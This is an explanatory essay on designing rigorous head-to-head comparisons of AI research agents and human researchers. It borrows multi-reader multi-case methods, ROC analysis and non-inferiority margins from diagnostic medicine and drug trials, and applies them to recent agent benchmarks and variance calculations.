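# Designing rigorous head-to-head comparisons of AI research agents and human researchers

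## Reader studies in diagnosis and how their parts correspond to research

A head-to-head comparison of AI research agents and human researchers gives both the same research problems, under stated limits of time and money, and scores them by the same rule. A research agent is a language model with tools, such as a code interpreter and access to the literature, that plans, runs and interprets experiments with little or no human help. The comparison matters for science in general, and especially for alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what their designers and users intend. Anyone who hands that work to agents needs to know whether its quality will suffer.

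Comparisons of AI research agents and human researchers are hard to design because researchers differ in skill, problems differ in difficulty, and graders disagree. Diagnostic medicine faced similar problems earlier. In 1995, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a neural-network machine for reading cervical smears (Petrick, Chen and colleagues, 2023, *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*). The field's usual method is the reader study, in which several clinicians, the "readers", interpret the same kind of cases, and investigators compare two ways of reading, or compare a machine with people.

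### A reader study of prostate scans

In *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images*, Twilt, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested whether software helps radiologists find clinically significant prostate cancer. They recruited 61 readers from 53 centres in 17 countries and collected MRI scans of 360 men. They randomly divided the readers and scans into six groups, so that each set of 60 scans had 8 to 11 readers.

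Each reader assessed a set of 60 scans twice, four weeks apart. In the first session, the software assisted with half of the scans by showing a map of suspicious regions and a score from 1 to 10. In the second, the reader saw the scans in a new order, with the two conditions swapped. For every scan, the reader marked lesions on a standard scale and gave the patient a suspicion score from 0 to 100. The reference standard came from biopsies, from the whole prostate where surgeons had removed it, and, for men without significant cancer, from at least three years of follow-up. By this standard, 122 of the 360 men had significant cancer.

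Sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom the reader calls positive, rose from 94.3% without the software to 96.8% with it. Specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom the reader calls negative, rose from 46.7% to 50.1%, so even with the software, readers flagged about half of the men who had no significant cancer. Both measures are needed because a reader who calls every scan positive has perfect sensitivity but zero specificity.

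When a reader gives a score instead of a yes or no, sensitivity and specificity depend on the cut-off. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against one minus specificity across all cut-offs. The area under the curve summarizes it as one number, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An area of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. The area was 0.882 for unaided readers, 0.916 for readers using the software, and 0.947 for the software alone.

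These measures can disagree. Mallett, Halligan and colleagues (2014), in *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, reanalysed a study in which ten radiologists looked for polyps in CT scans of 107 patients, with and without detection software, two months apart. With the software, one reader's sensitivity rose by 13% and specificity fell by only 4%, yet the area under that reader's curve went down. The radiologists had given no confidence score where they saw nothing, so the statisticians filled in zeros, and the curves were based on between 15% and 47% of the patients. Mallett and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate the problem, so the case doesn't show how often it occurs. In comparisons of researchers, too, the choice of summary measure can decide which arm (compared condition) comes out ahead.

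### Why several readers and several cases

If one radiologist reads ten thousand scans with and without software, the result measures that radiologist's gain very precisely but doesn't show how much another radiologist would gain. A study in which a hundred radiologists all read the same five scans leaves their gain on other scans unknown. Petrick and colleagues say the aim is a conclusion that generalises to both the intended patients and the intended users. This requires representative samples of both groups and an analysis that allows for variation in both. A study with that design and analysis is called a multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) study.

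The choice of readers can matter more than the software. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (Goh, Du and colleagues, 2025), 17 radiologists at one Singapore hospital read the same 500 mammograms. Without AI software, consultants had a sensitivity of 68.5% and senior residents 55.4%. The software raised sensitivity by 8.7 percentage points for the senior residents and 2 for the consultants. The consultants' gain was small enough to be chance, so a study that recruited only consultants would have found no clear benefit.

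*Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* tested the prostate task again with a commercial system, six readers and 100 patients. The area under the curve was 0.87 with the software and 0.86 without it, which was not a significant difference. This does not necessarily contradict the larger study, because a study with six readers and 100 patients can easily miss a gain of 0.03. The software was also different, so the two results cannot show whether the smaller study found no significant gain because its software was weaker or because it was too small to detect one.

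In FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), nonbinding guidance on software that marks suspicious regions in radiological images, the agency recommends the MRMC design. Its preferred form for statistical power is "fully crossed": every reader reads every case. The agency also advises investigators to

- fix the endpoints and the statistical analysis before the study starts;
- randomise readers, cases and reading conditions;
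- leave at least four weeks between two readings of the same case, so that memory fades;
- keep the clinicians who establish the truth separate from those who do the reading;
- test new software on new cases, because developers and readers can tune themselves to old ones.

The Singapore study shows why it helps to randomise the conditions. All 17 radiologists read without the software first and with it second, so anything they learned in the first round counts in the software's favour. Twilt and colleagues swapped the conditions halfway, so any effect of the session itself cancels out.

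### Software alone and software in a reader's hands

A standalone assessment measures the software's output against the reference standard, with little or no interpretation by a clinician. It is mostly computation, so it can cover far more cases than people could read. Petrick and colleagues explain that when a clinician has to interpret the output, FDA generally requires a reader study as well. In companion guidance, FDA treats the two assessments as separate parts of an application.

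The prostate study shows why. The software scored 0.947 by itself, but radiologists who used it improved only from 0.882 to 0.916, gaining just over half of its advantage over unaided readers. Nobody could have worked out the assisted score from the standalone one. The standalone score is also limited because the scans came from the same research consortium that had developed the software, and Twilt and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the software on patients from elsewhere.

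### What research agents can do in late 2026

Research agents are advancing quickly, so any description of them needs a date. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of off-the-shelf agents a topic or a whole field and access to papers and computing tools, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced research notes, paper-length drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they had checked by September 2026, but estimated that a full review would take them months. That same month, OpenAI announced a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under a smooth outside force. About ten thousand agents had found the proof in 88 hours.

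Gusev and Bernal Neira also collect test results. On Terminal-Bench Science, a set of 70 tasks from real research workflows, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 10%, GPT-5.6 Sol 22%, Claude Fable 5.1 53% and GPT-6 Astra 65%. In a 2026 study of open-ended work, an agent built on Opus 4.8 spent six days on the problems of two human teams who were preparing conference papers, and experts rejected both of its papers. ScientistTwo, a Google system that uses the same model for its coding and experiments, did better. It improved on the published method in 86 of 107 machine-learning problems, and human reviewers rated its papers on a par with accepted ones. The two studies are not a controlled comparison, because ScientistTwo's problems came with a program that scores results automatically and the evaluation was Google's own. They still suggest that a finding about "AI" should be read as a finding about the particular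 model, system and kind of problem tested.

### The correspondence

Most parts of a reader study have a counterpart in research.

| In a reader study | In a comparison of research | What the designer has to specify |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Researcher or team | Which researchers the result should apply to |
| Case, such as one patient's scan | Research problem | Where the problems come from |
| Reading: one reader on one case | Attempt: one researcher, team or agent run on one problem | The budget of time, money and computing |
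| Reference standard, such as a biopsy | Held-out metric or expert judgement | The scoring rule, before anyone sees results |
| Reading without software | Research by people alone | Which ordinary tools stay allowed |
| Reading with software | Research with an agent | Training and access for the people who use it |
| Standalone software | Agent alone | The model, its tools and any human intervention |

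A held-out metric is a score on data that nobody in the comparison could see or tune against.

The guidance from FDA has an appendix on sources of bias in reader studies, and the same translation works for its list:

- Selection bias arises when the cases or readers do not represent the target population. FDA's example is a handful of readers from one clinic; a handful of volunteers from one laboratory would do the same damage.
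- Spectrum bias arises when part of the range is missing, as when every research problem fits into an afternoon.
- Imperfect reference standard bias arises when the standard itself misclassifies cases. In research, a benchmark score may go up although the method is no better.
- Verification bias arises when the analysis covers only the cases whose truth somebody established. Gusev and Bernal Neira's clean record is open to it, unless the results they have checked so far are a fair sample of the rest.
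- Reading-order bias arises when a reader remembers the case from the competing condition.
- Context bias arises when disease is much more common in the study than in practice and readers adjust to that. Half of the Singapore mammograms showed cancer, and Goh and colleagues kept this from the readers. A researcher who knows that every problem in the set has a solution will also search differently from one at a real frontier.

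The FDA adds that readers may behave differently when no patient's treatment depends on their answer. Researchers may well also behave differently when their careers do not depend on the result.

### Where the correspondence breaks

A research attempt takes days, far longer than a diagnostic reading. In *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system*, one group of readers needed about 127 minutes unaided for a set of at least 70 mammogram cases, or less than two minutes a case. Because readings are so short, Twilt and colleagues could collect 61 × 60 × 2 = 7,320 of them. The agent's attempts on the conference problems took six days each, and 7,320 attempts of that length would add up to 43,920 days, or about 120 years. A research comparison will therefore have to rely on tens of attempts, perhaps a few hundred, and accept wide margins of error. Long attempts are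 also open to outside influences that a reading room excludes, such as advice from colleagues or a relevant paper that appears halfway through.

A researcher also cannot attempt the same problem twice afresh. Four weeks may be enough for a reader to forget one scan among 60, but a researcher would still remember which idea solved a problem and which ones failed. Research comparisons therefore cannot use the most efficient feature of the prostate study, in which each reader served as his or her own control on each case. The obvious alternative is to give each person different problems in the two conditions. One researcher works on problems A and B alone and on C and D with an agent, while a colleague does the reverse. This design needs several people and several problems to average out differences in skill and difficulty. Letting people work alone first and then giving them the agent on the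 same problem does not avoid the memory problem. FDA describes that sequence for scans and notes that it mixes the benefit of the software with the benefit of extra time.

Research output often needs a judge, and judges are unreliable too. Medical reference standards can also be imperfect. In the prostate study, 61 of the 360 men had follow-up but no biopsy, and the reference standard in the colon study was agreement between radiologists who had the colonoscopy reports. Open-ended research usually lacks even a standard that firm. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), experts formulated questions from AI research that was not yet public, then graded the agent's finished papers as if reviewing for a leading conference. Such a grade is a judgment, like a radiologist's reading of a scan. In controlled trials that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, peer reviewers caught only between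 a quarter and a third of the errors or weaknesses that experimenters had planted in a manuscript, and reviewers of the same manuscript agree only weakly. Judges therefore add a source of variation beyond researchers and problems, and a study with one judge has the same defect as a study with one reader. Judges may also grade papers differently if they can tell which ones came from an agent.

Finally, an agent, unlike a person, can repeat a problem cheaply with no memory of its last attempt. ScientistTwo cost an average of about 3,800 dollars per problem across 33 tasks. Repeated runs let an investigator see how much of an agent's result is luck, whereas a single attempt by each person doesn't separate luck from skill. Reruns can also lead to two mistakes. One is to compare the best of ten agent runs with a single human attempt without counting the other nine runs, or the work of picking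 the best one, as part of the agent's effort. The other is to count reruns as new problems. A hundred runs on two problems measure the agent's performance on those two very precisely but add almost no information about its performance on a third. For the same reason, investigators need to be careful about what they count as one attempt. The ten thousand agents that worked for 88 hours on the fluid equations made one attempt between them, because they shared one problem and one budget.

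## What "as well as human researchers" can mean

A laboratory that reports that its AI agents do research as well as human researchers might mean that an agent once solved a problem people had failed to solve, that agents solve problems as often as people do, or that the agents' average result is not much worse. The claim also doesn't specify which people the agents are being compared with. The same data can support one of these readings and contradict another. Statisticians call the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate its estimand. Investigators have to define the estimand before the study starts, because otherwise they can pick the most flattering reading afterwards.

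### One success and a success rate

An existence claim is that an agent has done something at least once, while a rate claim specifies how often it does so on a defined set of problems with a defined budget.

Many existence claims in mathematics were settled in 2026. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) recounts that an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In August, OpenAI published work on ten open problems by Astra, a model it had not yet released, and supplied a certificate for each in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. According to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), three of the ten results concern Erdős problems, and two others settle long-standing questions about infinite groups by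 showing that non-sofic groups exist and that Connes's rigidity conjecture is false.

One correct proof is enough to support a claim of this kind, without a human arm. But the agent's success rate remains almost unknown. An agent that solves 1% of problems has a 99.3% chance of at least one success if it tries 500 (1 − 0.99^500). An agent that solves half of its problems needs only seven tries for a 99.2% chance. If the laboratory publishes only the success, outsiders can't tell these two agents apart.

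OpenAI published more for the unit-distance problem. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, notes that the company reports the probability of solving the problem at different amounts of computing. That probability is a success rate over repeated runs on a single problem that the model is known to solve, so it doesn't apply to other problems.

Collections of published results have the same gap. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) counts 717 records of named open problems in papers that made substantive use of AI. Of these, 103 remain open and 93 are partly resolved. The other 521 make up 73% of the records, but this is not a success rate, because mathematicians mostly write a paper when something has worked, so problems on which AI made no progress are rarely counted. A community wiki that tracks AI work on Erdős's problems gives no number of attempted problems, as *From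 Solvers to Research* (2026) points out.

Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia went through all 700 problems marked "open" in a database of Erdős's questions. It solved four autonomously and helped find existing solutions to nine more in obscure papers, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). *From Solvers to Research* argues that 13 out of 700 isn't a success rate, because the 13 mix proofs with literature searches and nobody had independently checked that all 700 were open.

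*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) comes much closer. It tested AI models on 68 open problems chosen in advance, allowed 300 dollars for each, and formally verified every solution. Sixty-three problems stayed open. The success rate per attempt was 3%, or roughly 10,000 dollars per solved problem at 300 dollars an attempt. Only the newest model tested solved any. This gives a success rate at a known budget but no human rate to compare it with, because mathematicians' record on a list of open problems is zero by construction. A problem known to have been solved would not be on the list.

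### Better, equal, or not much worse

A study that scores agents and people on the same problems can support comparative claims. Let D be the agents' mean score minus the humans' mean score, on a scale where higher is better. The study yields an estimate of D and a 95% confidence interval, a range built so that it would contain the true D in 95% of repeated studies. Before the study, the investigators also fix a margin, Δ, the largest difference that they would accept as unimportant. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), issued as a draft, defines three claims by where the interval lies:

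- superiority, if the whole interval lies above 0;
- non-inferiority, if the whole interval lies above −Δ;
- equivalence, if the whole interval lies between −Δ and +Δ.

Suppose that reviewers grade papers from 1 to 10 and the margin is half a grade.

| 95% interval for agents minus humans | Superior | Non-inferior | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.9 | yes | yes | no |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | yes | yes | yes |
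| −0.3 to 0.4 | no | yes | yes |
| −0.4 to −0.1 | no | yes | yes |
| −0.9 to 0.7 | no | no | no |

With an interval of 0.1 to 0.4, the agents are both superior and equivalent. They are better, but by an amount the investigators had agreed to ignore. Ganju and Rom (2017), in *Non-inferiority versus superiority drug claims*, use such cases to distinguish statistical superiority from superiority that matters. With an interval of −0.4 to −0.1, the agents are significantly worse but still non-inferior.

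An interval of −0.9 to 0.7 doesn't settle whether agents do as well as human researchers. A paper would probably report it as "no significant difference", which readers easily mistake for equality. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* (Axelsson, 2025) explains that a study that is too small can miss a real difference.

The conclusion depends on the margin. If the margin were a whole grade instead of half a grade, the inconclusive result would count as equivalence. The European Medicines Agency warns against choosing an arbitrary margin just because a study of feasible size can meet it. It also doesn't accept a wider margin in exchange for advantages that investigators have assumed but not shown. People who test agents will be tempted to widen the margin because agents are fast and cheap, but speed and price should be considered in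 the decision as separate results.

Drug trials often tie the margin to how much the standard treatment improves on a placebo. In the agency's example, the standard treatment beats placebo by at least 10 points, so a margin of 4 preserves at least 60% of its benefit. In research, a naive baseline, such as a published method that nobody has tried to improve, could serve as the placebo. If human researchers gain 10 points over it, agents could fall 4 points short with the same margin and still pass, and someone would have to justify losing 40% of what researchers contribute. The agency doesn't accept the percentage alone as a justification.

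Margins can also add up across successive comparisons. Axelsson describes how a treatment that is non-inferior to a second one, which is non-inferior to a third, may be worse than the third by more than the margin. The same could happen with AI agents, because new models appear every few months and it would be convenient to test each against the last agent that passed. With a margin of half a grade, the third agent in such a chain could be 1.5 grades below the human researchers even though every agent passed its test.

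Noise and sloppy conduct tend to hide real differences, so they make non-inferiority easier to show and superiority harder. A trial's ability to detect a difference that exists is called its assay sensitivity. A comparison loses this ability if everyone solves the problems or no one does. The agency regards a trial with a third, placebo arm as scientifically ideal, because investigators can then check that the standard treatment beats the placebo. A research comparison could include an arm that should lose, such as an agent built on a two-year-old model.

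In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) ran a non-inferiority test on reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. They gave agents built on nine models two programs that 48 people had analysed in an earlier study, with five runs per agent and program. Each written report could earn up to seven points for understanding. The human reference group was the ten best performers on each program. The non-inferiority margin was one point, because even strong analysts sometimes miss a point.

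On the first program, the three models in the "frontier" group averaged 5.20 and the top humans 6.70. The lower confidence bound for the difference was −2.21, below the −1 threshold, so the group failed. On the second program, the averages were 5.07 and 5.50, and the group passed with a lower bound of −0.92. Within the group, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 each passed on both programs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro passed on neither. Kimi K3, a model from outside the group, also passed on both.

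The group's pass on the second program was also narrow. Doria and colleagues accepted a 5% risk of wrongly declaring non-inferiority, and the group's p-value was 0.0288. It would have failed under the European Medicines Agency's rule, which allows a 2.5% risk.

### Which humans

The same study has scores for the people outside the top ten, and they change the verdict.

| Mean points out of 7 | First program | Second program |
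|---|---|---|
| Ten best humans | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 humans | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Ten weakest humans | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| All 48 humans | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Frontier agents | 5.2 | 5.1 |

The frontier agents beat the average participant on both programs and trailed the top ten on both. The top ten are also a hard reference because Doria and colleagues picked them by points per unit of time on the same program they then used for the comparison, so the group includes people who did unusually well by chance.

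If researchers' scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the expected best score of two researchers is 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of four 1.03, and the best of ten 1.54. With a mean of 50 points and a standard deviation of 10, those are scores of 55.6, 60.3 and 65.4. An agent that scores 58 does better than 79% of researchers. It beats the expected best of two but not the expected best of four, so the investigators can reverse the result by hiring two more people.

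This affects how to read *AppSci-Bench* (2026), in which agents build AI systems for a simulated business user. Two people attempted each task, with a soft limit of four hours and an AI coding assistant, and their scores are reported separately. The agent's score is the mean of three successful builds, and on most tasks it is lower than the stronger person's score. But if three equally good contestants make one attempt each, any one of them will score below the better of the other two in two cases out of three. The result is therefore compatible with an agent that is as good as the people.

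Comparing an agent with a team of researchers requires testing teams, because individual scores don't determine how well a team will do. If four people each have a 20% chance of solving a problem and work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 59% (1 − 0.8^4). A real team may do better because its members build on one another's ideas, or worse because they all follow the same wrong one.

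*AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) ranks AI systems working without human help alongside 29 human teams in a data-science competition. Among models that received only a direct prompt, GPT-5.5 did best and came 11th. GPT-4o, a much older model, came 14th, near the median. Even GPT-4o could therefore be said to match the median team, but no system in the ranking matched the best teams. The median was also easy to match, because teams scored zero for anything they did not enter.

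At the other extreme, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That sample suits a study of general cognitive ability, but it would be close to useless for research, since most of these adults could not design an experiment on language models.

Somebody deciding whether to hand work to agents needs to compare them with the person who would otherwise do it. If that person is a first-year doctoral student, the right comparator is the average first-year student, regardless of how well a professor would do. If nobody would otherwise do the work, an agent well below human level may still be worth running, provided that checking its output doesn't cost more than the output is worth. The best of several human attempts is rarely a real alternative to using an agent, because a laboratory can assign a problem to the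 person with the best record but can't tell whose attempt is best until it has paid for all of them.

### Averages that flatter the AI

Even after investigators have chosen a group of people for the comparison, they can average the group's results wrongly. Radiologists of equal skill fall at different points on one ROC curve, depending on how readily they call a scan positive. *Docs are ROCs* (Oakden-Rayner and Palmer, 2020) shows that averaging their sensitivity and specificity separately produces a point below that curve, which understates the group's skill. The AI's curve is not averaged this way, so the error favours the AI.

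If one radiologist has 95% sensitivity and 50% specificity, and another has the reverse, their average sensitivity and average specificity are both 72.5%. Under the usual textbook assumption that scores for sick and healthy patients follow bell curves of equal spread, either radiologist would reach 79% on both measures by balancing the two types of error. An AI that scores 76% on both would beat the fictitious average reader, even though it is worse than either radiologist at telling sick patients from healthy ones.

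Oakden-Rayner and Palmer cite a review in which at least 70% of publications comparing people with AI models reported such averages or figures derived from them. They reanalysed a well-known comparison of a neural network with 22 dermatologists, using medical statisticians' methods for combining several studies of one test. The area under the dermatologists' summary curve was 0.97 (95% interval 0.96 to 0.98), compared with 0.94 for the network. Only 4 of the 22 dermatologists did worse than the supposed average dermatologist.

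They also reanalysed CheXNet, a neural network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. Its developers had compared it with four radiologists and reported that it had a significantly better F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive calls that are correct. In the reanalysis, CheXNet's area was 0.77 and the radiologists' was 0.73, with an interval from 0.66 to 0.83 for the radiologists. Since that interval includes 0.77, the evidence for a difference is weak.

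The original test allowed for chance in the choice of X-rays but not in the choice of radiologists, which is large with four radiologists. In a blog post also called *Docs are ROCs*, Oakden-Rayner describes this as merging several readers into one "uber-reader". Separate averaging was not the cause this time, because the average point lay close to the curve. The reanalysis also has a weakness, because Oakden-Rayner and Palmer had to read the radiologists' results off published graphs for CheXNet and most of the other studies.

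Researchers make similar trade-offs, for instance between announcing many findings and announcing only those likely to hold up. A study that separately averages the number of findings and their reliability across people could also produce a pair of averages that matches no real researcher.

### TasteVal and the best of about three experts

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compares models with human experts on research taste, which it defines as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. It fixes the problem in advance and tests the other two. Its eight unpublished tasks come from AI development and include selecting training data and making models resist adversarial prompts.

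The expert or model under test describes an experiment in words instead of writing code. A fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, runs it on a single H100, a high-end AI chip, and reports back. Nobody tells the coding agent whether a person or a model wrote the description. An attempt ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours in total.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand and did not let them use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline. The 20 models made six runs per task.

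The main measure is the compute multiplier, the ratio of the chip time that the experts and the model need for the same result. The calculation runs as follows:

1. Compare one model run with the expert baseline on the same task, and note which ended with the lower score.
2. Count the full 40 hours for the side with the lower score. For the other side, count the hours it took to first reach that score.
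3. Divide the expert's hours by the model's. A model that reaches the expert's final score after 20 hours gets 40/20 = 2. If the expert passed the model's final score after 10 hours, the model gets 10/40 = 0.25.
4. Take the geometric mean over the runs on each task and then over the tasks, so that a 2 and a 0.5 cancel out to 1.

This works badly for models far from expert level. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare each model with whichever of three references (GPT-4, the experts and Claude Opus 5.0) is closest to it in release date, then convert the result into expert units. The figures for the newest models depend partly on that conversion.

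Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.30, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and the whole interval is above 1, so the result supports superiority. The intervals for Claude Fable 5.1 (1.72, interval 0.75 to 3.70) and GPT-6 Astra (1.60, interval 0.77 to 3.02) include 1, so their results do not. These two would count as non-inferior only if the margin allowed a loss of about a quarter.

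The chip-time ratio was 2.30, but the final score of Opus 5.5, measured from a naive baseline, was only 1.14 times the experts' (interval 1.01 to 1.31). The first figure is more relevant to someone who is short of chips, and the second to someone who wants the best result within the 40 hours. METR describes the same kind of ratio using cost instead of chip time, and notes that it is the same at every target score only if the human and agent curves differ by a constant factor in spending.

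Comparing the model with only the best human attempt at each task sets a high bar. Twenty-four experts on eight tasks is an average of three per task, and the expected best of three is 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. The model's score is an average over all its runs, so Opus 5.5 beat a stronger opponent than the average expert. But the confidence interval, like CheXNet's, understates the uncertainty about experts in general. Jaffe and Sherburn resampled the tasks and the model runs but held the human results fixed, as if another three experts would have produced the same best attempt. The reported lower limit of 1.15 leaves little margin for this additional uncertainty.

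The tasks also come with a visible score, which most research lacks. On four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the metric and the validation data and told the models only that a held-out score existed. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057, though with four tasks neither drop is statistically significant. The experts always had the metric and might also have done worse without it, so the lower multipliers may understate how well the models would compare with experts under equal conditions.

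Jaffe and Sherburn name biases in both directions. The tasks are quick to check, fit on one chip and require no coordination with others, which may favor the models. But Jaffe and Sherburn did little to draw out the models' best performance, and a run by Opus 5.5 cost 282 dollars on average against 9,123 for an expert's, so models with an equal budget might do better. They also classified 540 model submissions by novelty and found none with a structural component new to the literature. The experts' submissions had none either. TasteVal thus compares how skillfully models and experts improve known methods, and a rare invention by either would hardly show up in its results.

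### When a few projects carry most of the value

Rare inventions can decide the comparison. An agent's projects might always be worth 2, in whatever units measure value, while human researchers' projects are worth 1 with probability 0.95 and 15 with probability 0.05. The human mean is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 15 = 1.7, so the agent wins on the mean. It also wins in 95% of random pairings of one project from each side. But if each side completes 100 projects and only the best counts, the agent scores 2 and the humans score 15 unless all 100 of their projects are worth 1. The probability of that is 0.95^100, or about 0.006, so the humans win with probability of about 0.994.

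The order changes with fewer than 100 projects. The expected best of n human projects is 1 + 14 × (1 − 0.95^n), which is 1.7 for one project and already 2.4 for two.

The right summary depends on what the research is for. Routine safety tests of new models all have to be done, and their values add up, so the agents win by 200 to 170 over 100 projects. With new training methods, only the best one matters, because everyone can copy it and ignore the rest.

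A small study could easily miss the difference. With 20 human projects, the chance that none is worth 15 is 36% (0.95^20). The investigators would then record a 1 for every human project and a 2 for every agent project. Because they would see no variation in either group, they would conclude with great confidence that the agent is twice as good.

The agents might just as well be the ones with the long tail, since their runs are cheap to repeat. The proofs of 2026 could be the best results from a very large number of attempts. In alignment research the worst results matter too, because a project that wrongly declares a dangerous model safe has negative value, and a comparison of best results would miss it. Investigators who expect outcomes this uneven can report the mean along with the share of projects above a high threshold and the share below a low one, with both thresholds fixed in advance.

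## Variation among researchers, problems and repeated runs

The result of a comparison between agents and human researchers depends on which people and problems were sampled, and the confidence interval has to allow for that.

Competent researchers can disagree even when they start from the same data. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a project in which 29 teams tested whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. A study that hired one of these teams at random as its human arm would have had a 31% chance of recording "no significant bias" as the human answer.

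### Fixed and random effects

Investigators can treat the participating researchers as a random effect, meaning a sample from a larger population, or as a fixed effect, which limits the conclusion to those participants. They face the same choice for problems. In a simple comparison of averages, the choice changes the uncertainty around the estimated gap between agents and humans, but not the estimate itself.

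*FOCUS* (2026) evaluates an AI model of the same name that diagnoses tissue samples during brain and spine surgery. Part of the evaluation compared the model with the average of six readers. The significance test repeatedly swapped the model's and the readers' results on randomly chosen cases and measured how often these swaps produced a difference at least as large as the observed one. Every reshuffle used the same six readers, so the test accounts for variation among cases but not among readers.

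A random-effects analysis doesn't correct for a biased sample. If all the researchers are volunteers from one laboratory, the wider interval it produces still applies only to people like those volunteers.

### One algorithm against a sample of readers

In 1992, Dorfman, Berbaum and Metz published a method for analysing radiology studies that treats both readers and cases as random effects. It leaves out one case at a time, recomputes each reader's area under the ROC curve, and uses the change to calculate how much that case contributed. It then applies an analysis of variance to these contributions. In 1995, Obuchowski and Rockette proposed another such method, which models the areas directly and allows for correlation between the errors of readers who saw the same cases. Petrick and colleagues list both methods, along with later ones, and note that the Obuchowski-Rockette approach also works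 for yes-or-no outcomes.

These methods were meant for readers who work under two conditions, such as with and without software, so they don't fit a comparison between one algorithm and several people. Chakraborty's online chapter *Standalone CAD* adapts the Obuchowski-Rockette model to this comparison, using nine radiologists and one detection program on the same mammograms. The method subtracts the program's area under the curve from each radiologist's and tests whether the average difference is zero. The average difference was 0.032, with the radiologists averaging 0.849 and the program scoring 0.817.

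The variance of that average difference is V/J + C, where J is the number of radiologists and V is the variance among their differences from the program. C is the covariance between those differences, which arises because they all come from the same mammograms. Chakraborty's estimates are V = 0.000878 and C = 0.000924.

| | Standard error | 95% interval for the difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
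| Cases fixed (C left out) | 0.010 | 0.009 to 0.055 | 0.012 |
| Cases random | 0.032 | −0.031 to 0.094 | 0.32 |

The radiologists are significantly better than the program when the cases are treated as fixed, but when the cases are treated as random, the data are compatible with no difference or with a better program. Adding radiologists would hardly have helped, because C doesn't shrink as J grows. Even a thousand radiologists reading the same mammograms would leave a standard error of 0.030. Radiologists also located more of the cancers than the program did when both flagged 20% of healthy cases, and this difference stayed significant with random cases, although the p-value rose from 0.00015 to 0.04.

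An earlier team fit a similar comparison into standard software by entering four copies of the program's ratings, as if they came from four readers. Chakraborty shows that this method gives the right p-value but estimates the variance among radiologists as zero, which makes it unsuitable for planning the size of a study.

Chakraborty treats the program's score on a given set of cases as a constant, because it varies far less from run to run than radiologists vary from one another. Research agents can produce quite different work on each run, so a comparison that includes them needs another term for run-to-run variation.

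### The variance of the estimated gap

Suppose that a study has K problems. On each problem, m researchers make one attempt each, and none of them works on any other problem. An agent makes n separate runs on each problem, and reviewers grade all the results from 1 to 10. The uncertainty builds up as follows:

1. Each problem has a true gap, which is the agent's average grade over endless runs minus the average grade of all eligible researchers. The study aims to estimate D, the average of this gap over all the problems of interest.
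2. The true gap varies from problem to problem with variance G, because some problems suit agents better than others. Difficulty that affects both sides equally cancels out.
3. Human attempts on one problem vary with variance H, through differences in skill and luck. The average of m attempts has variance H/m.
4. Agent runs on one problem vary with variance E, so the average of n runs has variance E/n.
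5. The observed gap on one problem therefore has variance G + H/m + E/n. Averaging over K independent problems divides this by K.

The variance of the estimated gap is therefore

G/K + H/(mK) + E/(nK),

and its square root is the standard error.

Suppose G = 0.25, H = 0.36 and E = 0.09. The standard deviations are then 0.5 grades for the true gap across problems, 0.6 for human attempts and 0.3 for agent runs. With eight problems, three researchers per problem and six runs per problem, the three terms are 0.0313, 0.0150 and 0.0019. Their sum is 0.0481, so the standard error is 0.219.

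If the investigators treated the eight problems as fixed, they would drop the first term and report a standard error of 0.130. If agents and humans were equally good on average, about one in four studies analyzed this way would produce a significant difference, instead of the intended one in twenty.

The table compares ways of enlarging or rearranging the study. Its last column shows the typical 95% interval when the observed gap is zero. With eight problems, the interval extends 2.36 standard errors each way instead of the usual 1.96, because the investigators estimate the variance from only eight gaps.

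| Problems | Researchers per problem | Researchers in total | Runs per problem | Standard error | Interval around zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 24 | 6 | 0.219 | ±0.52 |
| 8 | 3 | 24 | 12 | 0.217 | ±0.51 |
| 8 | 6 | 48 | 6 | 0.202 | ±0.48 |
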